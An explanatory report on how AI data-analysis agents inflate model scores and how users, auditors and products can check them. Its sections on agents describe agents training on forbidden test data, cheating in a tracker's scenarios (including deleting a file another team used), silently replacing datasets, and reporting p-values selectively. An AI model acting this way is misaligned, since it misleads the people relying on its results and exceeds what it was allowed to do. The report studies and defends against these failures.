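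The researchers defined two equally reasonable kinds of accuracy and arranged the test data so that scores on one would be worse. They found no sign that either agent deliberately reported the one with the better score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which metric the request listed first. With one metric listed first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, and with the other listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs, using other measures such as F1 or the error on the training data. A ward manager who asked for AUPRC could receive plain accuracy instead.

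### Agents that trained on the test questions

Newer agents have trained on test data even when the rules forbade it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to improve a small language model's performance on a particular test, for example in mathematics, programming or health advice. Each agent had up to ten hours and one graphics processor, and was not allowed to train on the test questions.

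A language model then audited the agents' code and data. In the later and larger part of the study, it raised 23 flags for contamination, meaning that test material had entered the training data. The flags were spread over five agents, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, the most of any agent, and the highest overall score. The benchmark gives a flagged run the score of the original model, so contamination that the auditor caught didn't help an agent's result.

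Rank and colleagues warn that their auditor may have missed some violations and flagged others wrongly. The agents often mentioned the rule in their notes, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the violations. The models date from early 2026 or earlier.

### Competitions that a model remembers

An agent can benefit from test material without breaking any rule. When a Kaggle competition ends, winners often describe their methods and others publish complete programs. Language models train on much of this text, so an agent that later enters the same competition may recall which kind of model won and which inputs mattered. The original competitors had to find this out for themselves.

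MLE-bench usually takes its test rows from a competition's original training data, so the outcomes of those rows have also been public for years. A language model is unlikely to reproduce thousands of outcomes from memory, but it could well remember the method behind a winning entry. If so, the model it builds is as good as its score on the hidden test rows, but the medal overstates the agent's skill on new problems such as the ward manager's table, for which nobody has published a winning method.

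In 2024, Chan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o scored higher on competitions it was familiar with. They estimated familiarity from how well the model predicted the text of each competition's web pages, and found no link between familiarity and score. They also rewrote the descriptions to disguise the competitions, and the agent did about as well as before. These results suggest that familiarity did not inflate GPT-4o's scores, but newer models have trained on more recent text and may have memorized more.

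### Cheating and honest mistakes

NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for a form of cheating in which an agent solves a test using information it was not meant to have and would not have in the situation the test imitates. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and notes that this can make a model seem to have an ability it lacks.

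An inflated score can come from cheating or from an honest methodological error. An agent cheats if it gets a result in a way that it has been told, or can tell, isn't allowed. It makes an honest error if it does the task as it understands it but gets the method wrong. A clearer request can be enough to fix an honest error, as it was for GPT-6 Astra in *LeakBench*, but explaining the rule again would do little to stop an agent that already knows it from cheating.

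It isn't always clear whether an agent trained on test data deliberately. A public website offered the questions for one of the tests in *PostTrainBench* under the label "train," and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on them, apparently without noticing that they were test questions. Rank and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, a common term for getting a high score without doing the intended task, but it looks more like an honest mistake.

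In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which agents using current models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes rates for four more models, taken from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the same test.

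| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) has a broad definition of cheating that includes tampering with the scoring and overstepping boundaries. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

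These rates don't measure how likely a model's accuracy score is to be wrong, because an agent can cause data leakage without cheating. In *LeakBench*, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model at the top of the table, did this when the request gave no prediction time.

### What an auditor finds in the logs

A code checker can't find a test result that the agent discarded, because the final script may contain no trace of it. The agent's log may still record the result. To test how much the logs help, Luo and colleagues had a May 2025 preview of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash audit projects from the two research agents. For each of four problems, they assembled 200 examples, half of which had the problem. The model first received only the finished paper, then the paper with the logs and code.

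| Problem | Accuracy, paper only | Accuracy, with logs and code | Problems caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of dataset | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

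The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. It improved on every problem when it had the logs and code, and improved most on leakage.

Even with an accuracy of 80%, the auditor would give many false warnings. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models have leakage, close to the share that Yang and colleagues found in public notebooks. The auditor would flag 249 of them and also 154 of the 700 clean ones, so about four in ten warnings would be false. Of the 597 models that passed, 51 would still have leakage. If only 100 of the 1,000 had leakage, fewer than a third of the warnings would be correct.

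Real leakage may also be harder to find than the examples in this test. The research agents hadn't trained on test data, so the researchers planted the leaks by hand, for example by changing the code to add the test data to the training data, and edited the logs to match. A length-of-stay column, or admissions from the same patient in both the training and test sets, would be harder to notice.

Auditors often can't get the logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found released code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Private users have easier access, because the agent's log is usually created in their own account or on their own computer.

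### Newer auditors

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested a system in which a language model from one company checks the work of a model from another. The main auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each item several times, and the study counted an item as flagged if it found a serious fault in any reading.

| Material | Readings | Faulty items flagged | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
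| Short programs | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Short programs, read by GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Scientific code, with the whole problem as the task | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, with one step as the task | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Reports with an error repeated in every file | 4 | 92% | 16% |
| Data tables | 4 | 46.4% | 2.9% |

The rates for short programs are low partly because all the faulty programs had already passed a set of visible tests, which screened out obvious mistakes. In many of the missed cases, the instructions were also ambiguous about the right answer. The two rows on scientific code cover the same programs. When the task description covered a whole research problem, the auditor flagged correct steps for not solving all of it. Naming the step as the task removed many of these false alarms, but also some correct warnings.

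The test with reports is closest to the ward manager's situation. Dong built 74 small packages, each with a program, its log, a file of results and a written report, and put an error into a copy of each. In 49 copies the files contradicted each other, and in the other 25 the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results and the report. A simple program that traced every number to its source caught all 49 contradictions but none of the 25 consistent errors. The language model caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out from the code what the result should have been. It also flagged 12 of the 74 original packages, eight of which had a real defect that Dong had overlooked.

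Tracing reported numbers back to the log would not have exposed the invented datasets either, because if a run really produces 100% accuracy on made-up data, the reported score will match the log. Exposing them would also require checking which data file the program read.

The language model auditor was weakest at comparing many rows. In tables of 120 rows, it flagged none of the 20 with duplicated rows and none of the 20 with a shuffled outcome column. A validator written from each table's documentation caught 92 of the 140 faulty tables without a false alarm, and the two together caught 112.

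These rates depend heavily on the auditor's instructions. Adding one sentence that told it to look for what the visible tests don't cover raised the number of faulty programs it flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. The faults were mostly general errors in code, results and data, so the study doesn't show how often a current auditor would catch leakage in a predictive model.

### Replaying an agent to correct its result

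*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reruns an agent to measure how selectively it chooses its results, whereas an auditor looks for evidence that it chose a result selectively. The method applies to p-values, which give the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so only 5% of results should be significant when there is no real effect.

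Four agents analyzed simulated trials of a job program that had no effect on any outcome, with instructions to produce a "compelling, defensible finding." Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%. Across all four agents, the rate ranged from 54% to 98%. The data included nine outcomes, each measured twice. If these 18 measurements were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in 60% of datasets, even before an agent tried subgroups.

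To correct the p-value, the method estimates how much more often the agent picks an analysis when the analysis happens to look good:

1. The agent analyzes the full data and reports one analysis with its p-value, *p*.
2. A program draws many random subsets of the data and runs the agent's saved code on each.
3. The program sorts the subsets into favorable ones, where the p-value is no higher than *p*, and the rest.
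4. Fresh copies of the agent receive some subsets of each kind, with the original request, and choose an analysis for themselves.
5. The researcher counts how often they choose the original analysis. This share is *a*<sub>1</sub> for the favorable subsets and *a*<sub>0</sub> for the others.

If there is no real effect, a share *p* of all datasets is favorable. The agent picks this analysis on a share *p* × *a*<sub>1</sub> of datasets that are favorable and (1 − *p*) × *a*<sub>0</sub> that aren't. The corrected p-value is the favorable part of the total:

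corrected p-value = *p a*<sub>1</sub> / (*p a*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*) *a*<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose *p* is 0.02 and the copies choose the analysis on 60% of the favorable subsets but only 20% of the others. The corrected value is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.196) = 0.058, which is no longer significant. If the copies chose it equally often on both kinds of subset, the p-value would stay at 0.02.

In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. It doesn't rely on the agent's account of its own behavior, which can be misleading. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it picked an analysis 2.42 times as often when its result was significant. Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this didn't solve the problem, because the agents had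 chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data.

The method needs many runs. The simulated trials used 240 replays for each original analysis in one version and 640 in another, each on a subset with a tenth of the participants. A tenth of a 500-row table would be only 50 rows, and an agent might behave differently on so little data. The agent must also choose the same analysis in enough of the replays, which is unlikely after a request as vague as "find me something interesting." The method also requires independent units, so a patient's admissions would have to stay together, and it can't be used on time series.

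For a predictive model, test rows that the agent has never received give an unbiased score with much less effort than replay. Replay is more useful for checking whether an effect exists, such as whether a new procedure on the ward reduced deaths.

It also assumes that the agent correctly reports which analysis it ran. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent" and recommend having a stronger model review a weaker one's reports. If an agent replaced the data without reporting it, as Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes did, the assumption would be false, and the corrected p-value could be as wrong as the original.

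## What a non-expert receives and can check

The ward manager can find out whether a model's score is too high without reading code. Most of the useful checks need only a spreadsheet and some planning before uploading the data. Current products seldom prompt users to run these checks, and the few studies of people reviewing an AI's analysis suggest that reading its explanation is not enough.

### What current products deliver

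Amazon's SageMaker Canvas lets users build models without writing code and has a chat assistant, Amazon Q Developer. AWS offers the assistant to "users of all skill levels" in its launch notice, *Amazon Q Developer can now guide SageMaker Canvas users through ML development* (2024). After a build, the assistant summarizes the model's scores, according to AWS's *Generative AI assistance for solving ML problems in Canvas*. Oracle's *About Data Science Agent* describes an agent that works inside a company's database and takes requests in plain language. Google Cloud's *Use the Data Science Agent* and Databricks' *Use Genie Code for data science* describe agents for people who work in notebooks, and Google expects its agent's users to know how to write code.

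| Product | Data split in the guide | Score the user sees | Main warnings in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker Canvas | Training and validation | Summary of several metrics | Possible leakage, in a report the user must request |
| Oracle's agent | Training, validation and test, on request | Validation scores, and a test score on request | Long chats, slow training, reuse of old tables and models |
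| Google's agent | Can make training, validation and test sets | Can give a test score | File types, regions, delays at first use |
| Databricks' Genie Code | Not stated | Accuracy and AUC, in a sample request | Running code or data the user doesn't trust |

Canvas can build up to 250 models and keeps the one that performs best, according to AWS's *How custom models work*. AWS's *Advanced model building configurations* gives 80% training and 20% validation as a common split and says the validation data is used to measure performance. It doesn't mention a third part, although AWS's *Splits and data leakage*, a guide for engineers, recommends splitting data into at least three parts.

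If the system also uses the validation rows to choose the winning model, that model's score includes selection bias. For tables of up to 100 MB, the automatic setting runs only 5 to 10 trials and combines the resulting models, so the bias is probably modest. By the earlier formula, the best of ten equally good models would score 2.8 points too high on 500 validation rows. If the user switches to the other search mode, the default limit is 100 trials, which would raise the figure to 4.5 points.

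One Canvas report can warn of leakage. It tests each column on its own and scores the column's predictive power from 0 to 1. A score of 1 often indicates leakage, according to AWS's *Get Insights On Data and Data Quality*. This test would catch a copy of the outcome column but probably not length of stay, since in the Alzheimer's data even a model with length of stay, procedures and charges among its inputs reached an AUC of only 0.828. The report would more likely list length of stay among the most useful columns.

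When a user asks Oracle's agent for the best model, the agent compares algorithms on validation data, then retrains the winner on the training and validation rows together. The scores the user receives are therefore from a slightly different model. Oracle calls a test on held-out data the most reliable estimate, but the user has to ask for it. Oracle's sample requests include predicting whether a bank's customers will subscribe and how long a call will last. If both columns are in one table, call length may look like a useful input for predicting subscriptions, but it isn't known before the call.

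Tools also have different defaults for handling time order. Google's AutoML service splits rows at random unless the user chooses otherwise, and Google Cloud's *Data splits for tabular data* recommends random splits for data that don't change over time. Kumo, a prediction tool documented by NVIDIA, tests on the most recent period by default.

### What users notice

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues gave ChatGPT data from four published clinical studies, and the models it built performed about as well as those built by specialists (*Large language models streamline automated machine learning for clinical studies*, *Nature Communications*, 2024). The researchers ran ChatGPT themselves, so the study doesn't show what an untrained clinician would have noticed.

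Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, warn that easy-to-use tools encourage people to build models without understanding how their choices affect the score. They support this with a classification of leakage and tests on synthetic data, but they didn't study users.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses by a language model, including a model to predict sales. The participants read plain-language explanations instead of code. Each task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus. Even so, the participants didn't consistently detect any of the flaws, and every participant missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones, so non-experts may overlook a report's failure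 to state when the prediction would be made.

In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the explanations into clear steps. Eight of nine readers then noticed that the AI had tested a single price when asked about a range, compared with five of ten before. When the explanation also listed alternative methods, only four of nine noticed.

In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had 15 people use an agent to build models for two tasks, with 30 minutes for each. Nine didn't consider themselves experts on agents. Five participants saw the agent's raw logs, and the other ten used one of two interfaces that summarized its work and flagged suspicious steps. The researchers counted a task as a success if the user finished in time and the model had no mistakes in its preparation, training or evaluation.

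| | Raw logs | Summaries and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on agents | 4 of 4 tasks | 8 of 8 |
| Others | 1 of 6 | 10 of 12 |

The gap between the non-experts' results is large, but all seven failed attempts lasted the full 30 minutes, so the warnings and summaries may have helped people finish on time more than they helped them find errors.

Users of the MUSE interface, which offered ready-made repairs, asked for seven revisions in response to warnings about methods, such as relying on a single split. Warnings about what the data meant led to only two revisions and one question. Non-experts should have an advantage in judging warnings about meaning, but these participants were working with unfamiliar data on topics such as food delivery and customer churn. The ward manager might judge such warnings better when they concern the ward's own table.

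The two interfaces with warnings had the same success rate, but users trusted MUSE's results more, so trust is a poor guide to whether a model is sound.

Another user study, *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025), compared a language-model interface with ordinary programming. It measured how often and how efficiently 15 participants with varied technical backgrounds completed tasks. No published study seems to have had untrained people use an agent to build a predictive model from their own data, then tested the model on new cases to check the score they received.

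### Listing when each input becomes known

The manager's request could include three sentences:

> Make the prediction 24 hours after the patient arrives. Don't use anything staff enter in the record after that. List every input, the columns it comes from, and when its value enters the record.

Some agents in *LeakBench* stopped using late inputs after a similar instruction, while others didn't. The list lets the manager check whether the agent used any. It should give the time of entry as well as the time of the event, because entry can be delayed, as Ghani and colleagues describe.

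| Input | Time of the event | Time of entry | Usable at hour 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sodium value | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Yes |
| Result of a blood culture taken on arrival | Hour 1 | Hour 60 | No |
| Length of stay | Whole stay | Discharge | No |

The agent can only guess from the column names when each value was entered, so someone who knows the record system has to confirm the times. A quick test is to pick a patient who arrived yesterday and try to fill in every input by hand. If the model uses length of stay, the manager will find that it isn't known yet.

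This test can miss a column that staff fill in early and correct later, since the old table contains only the corrected value. The list also doesn't show how the rows were selected. Ghani and colleagues warn against using later information to choose training rows, for example by including only people who received a service in the following three months. On the ward, the equivalent would be a table of only those patients whose diagnosis a specialist later confirmed.

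### Keeping back recent rows

Before uploading anything, the manager can sort the table by admission date and move the latest 400 rows to a separate file. Once the model is final, the manager submits those rows without their outcomes and compares the predictions with what happened.

Suppose the outcome is whether a patient will still be in the hospital on day five, and the agent claims an accuracy of 90%. On the 400 rows, the model is right 320 times, or 80%. The standard error is

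√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02,

so the 95% interval is 80% ± 1.96 × 2 points, or about 76% to 84%. The claimed 90% is far outside it, and bad luck with these 400 rows can't plausibly explain the difference.

The result could be due to leakage, selection bias or a change in the patients. Keeping back another 400 random rows from the earlier months would help narrow down the cause. If the model gets about 80% of those right too, the claimed score was probably wrong from the start. If it gets about 90% right, the patients or the records may have changed.

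The calculation assumes the rows are independent, but repeated admissions of the same patient are not. If the 400 rows came from 100 patients with four admissions each, and the model was either right about all four or wrong about all four for each patient, the interval would widen to 72–88%. To test the model on new patients only, the manager also has to remove from the 400 rows any patient who also appears in the uploaded table.

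The manager should store the file somewhere the agent can't reach, because a table in the same database isn't really held back. Oracle's agent searches the database for relevant tables if the user doesn't select any, and Databricks gives Genie Code access to the data its user can access. The manager should also use the file only once. If the manager asks for improvements after seeing the 80% and tests again on the same rows, those rows become validation data.

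Testing a model on held-back rows doesn't expose an input that was recorded too late to use, such as length of stay, if those rows contain it too. The hidden rows in a benchmark have the same limitation. To catch the problem, the manager would need the held-back records as they stood at hour 24.

**Rare outcomes** need far more rows. If 2% of patients die, 400 rows contain about eight deaths. Accuracy means little here, so the manager should look at how many deaths the model flags. The table shows the 95% interval, calculated by an exact method, for a model that flags three quarters of the deaths.

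| Rows kept back | Deaths | Deaths flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 6 | 35% to 97% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 30 | 59% to 87% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 75 | 65% to 83% |

AUC doesn't solve the problem, because with eight deaths an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.09. Holding out 5,000 rows would leave the agent only half of the table and about half of the 200 deaths for training. Holding out 2,000 rows is a reasonable compromise, but the interval will still be wide, and the ward manager should report it with the score. The manager should also count the false alarms, because a model that flags every patient will flag every death.

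### Comparing with a simple rule

A model's score means little unless the reader knows how well a simple rule would do. In the five-day example, suppose 300 of the 400 patients had left by day five. Predicting that every patient will leave by then is right 75% of the time, so the model's 80% is a gain of 5 percentage points.

The manager can check whether that gain might be luck by counting the rows that only the model got right and the rows that only the simple rule got right. If the counts were 50 and 30, for example, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time if neither was better. Comparing the model with whatever the ward already relies on, such as a nurse's estimate or a paper scoring chart, would be a stronger test.

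In Virk and Liu's study, the AI recommended a random forest for predicting sales because its mean squared error, about 134 million, was lower than that of a linear regression. The square root is about 11,600, which is the typical size of an error in the units of the sales column. The participants couldn't tell whether that was good, because the explanation didn't compare it with the error from always predicting average sales.

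Leakage makes any simple rule easier to beat, so beating one doesn't show that a model is free of leakage. A very large lead should raise suspicion. In *From Intent to AI Pipelines*, Ali, Galasso-Carbonnel and Sahraoui (2026) present an agent for scientists without AI expertise, which they tested by playing the users themselves. One task was to estimate the severity of Parkinson's disease from 5,875 voice recordings. The agent's model had an average error of 0.30 points on a scale of motor symptoms, compared with 4.5 for a published expert model.

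The agent's model had an error one fifteenth the size of the experts', which Ali and colleagues take as a sign that their agent can outperform experts. But the recordings come from only 42 people, about 140 from each, and the account of the experiment doesn't mention keeping all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. With a random split, the model could have recognized the speakers and predicted well because each person's severity changes slowly. That might explain the small error.

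### Shuffling the outcomes

In this check, the manager shuffles the outcome column, leaves the other columns unchanged, and has the agent run its saved code on the shuffled data. The other columns can't predict shuffled outcomes, so the AUC should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher AUC means that the code leaks information or reports the best of several models' scores, which was high by chance.

A check with shuffled outcomes has to rerun the whole process, including the choice of inputs. If the agent keeps the inputs it chose with the real outcomes and only retrains the model, the check can miss leakage from the input selection. Apicella and colleagues mention a now-retracted 2017 study on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people, which had 254 citations. After other researchers corrected its input selection, the model had no predictive power. Shuffled outcomes would probably have exposed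 the problem, because selecting inputs with all the data finds chance matches in shuffled outcomes too.

| Mistake | Likely score with shuffled outcomes |
|---|---|
| Choosing among many inputs with all the rows | Well above chance |
| Copying the rare cases before the split | Well above chance |
| Reporting the best of many validation scores | Somewhat above chance |
| Using an input recorded too late | Chance |
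| Having duplicates in the original table | Chance |
| Having one patient on both sides of the split | Chance |

Length of stay passes because shuffling the outcomes breaks its link with death. Duplicates and returning patients pass because each row gets its own random outcome, so recognizing a row or a patient no longer helps the model predict it.

For the third mistake, the check also shows how large the effect is. With 40 deaths in the validation data, the best of 30 useless models would have an AUC of about 0.59 if their scores were independent. A single shuffle can give an unusual result, so 19 shuffles are better. If the model has no real predictive ability, its score has only a 1 in 20 chance of being higher than all 19 scores from the shuffled data.

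The manager can shuffle a column in a spreadsheet but has to trust the agent to run the same code each time. If the agent starts a new search on every shuffled table, the reruns would also take 19 times as long as the original job.

### Watching the model in use

Using the model on current patients will expose any input that is recorded too late, because it won't be available yet when the model makes its prediction. The manager should save each prediction with its date and inputs, add the outcome when it is known, and compare the predictions with the outcomes every month.

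At first, the staff who treat the patients shouldn't see the predictions, because if a doctor acts on a correct warning and saves the patient, the warning will look like a false alarm.

This gives an answer quickly when the outcome is common. With 200 admissions a month and an accuracy of 80%, the monthly figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so a model with a true accuracy of 70% would soon be noticeable. Deaths take much longer to count because, at a death rate of 2%, the ward would see four a month and need ten months to reach 40.

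### What reporting checklists ask for

Researchers have written several checklists for studies that use predictive models. Researchers use Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets to argue that they kept training and test data apart, that every input is legitimate, and that the test data represent the cases the claim is about. REFORMS extends this to 32 questions about a whole study, from its goal to the limits of its claims. TRIPOD+AI lists 27 items that a report on a clinical prediction model should contain. PROBAST+AI is for people who review such models and has separate questions about how researchers built a model and how they evaluated it.

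These lists are written for readers with some training, but the ward manager could use a few of their items. Baygin and colleagues say that a report should do more than state that "10-fold cross-validation was used". It should also give the independent unit, the number of cases in each class, how missing data were handled and how the builder chose the model. An agent could fill in much of this from its own log.

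| Item | What the agent can supply | How a lay reader can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and prediction time | Only what the user said | Compare it with the planned use |
| Source and dates of the rows | Counts and date ranges | Compare them with the original export |
| Time each input becomes known | A guess from column names | Ask records staff, or fill in the inputs for a current patient |
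| Deaths in each part of the data | Exact counts | Add them up and compare with the table |
| Patients on both sides of the split | Two lists of patient numbers | Look for repeats in a spreadsheet |
| Treatment of missing values | The code and a description | Needs a specialist |
| Number of models tried | A count from the log | Difficult, since the agent may have run others elsewhere |
| Final score and margin | The calculation | Recalculate it on rows kept back |

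A completed checklist isn't evidence by itself, because a language model can write a convincing answer to every item. The research agents that Luo and colleagues studied didn't mention in their papers that they had replaced datasets. So the row counts are worth checking. If the export had 10,000 rows and the parts the agent split it into add up to 2,000, the agent didn't use the whole table.

### Who should do the checking

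The agents' makers mostly leave checking to the user. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to verify critical results themselves, and its data analysis guide suggests spot-checking a couple of key numbers. Spot-checking catches arithmetic errors and invented figures but not leakage, because recalculating a score from leaky predictions produces the same inflated score. DNAnexus, which sells software for biological data, goes further and says in its *Usage and Limitations* that a "qualified scientist or data professional" should review everything its AutoML assistant produces before critical use. That is sensible, but the manager turned to an agent because no such person was available.

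Only the user can state what the model is for and withhold some rows of data from the agent, and both take minutes. Expecting more from someone without training would be unreasonable, because participants in Virk and Liu's study noticed little even when they were paid to look for flaws.

The product's maker is in the best position to handle the split and the score. A product could prompt the user for the prediction time before building anything, set aside the latest rows by default, hide their outcomes from the agent and show the test score first. Kumo's default shows that testing on recent data doesn't have to depend on the user. Each such change would reach every customer, including those who have never heard of leakage. But the maker can't know when a particular hospital enters its blood results, and a product that requires a date column will be inconvenient for people whose data have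 none.

A second agent can read the whole log, which no user will do, and use it to write questions for the manager. It also raises false alarms and may miss the same mistakes as the first agent, so its approval shouldn't replace testing the model on rows kept back from the first agent.

An outside reviewer, such as a hospital statistician, costs the most but can look at the original records and question the staff who enter them. A test on held-back rows is probably enough for a model that only helps plan bed linen orders, but if the model will influence which patients a doctor sees first, the hospital should have a reviewer check the inputs and the split between training and test data before anyone acts on a prediction.
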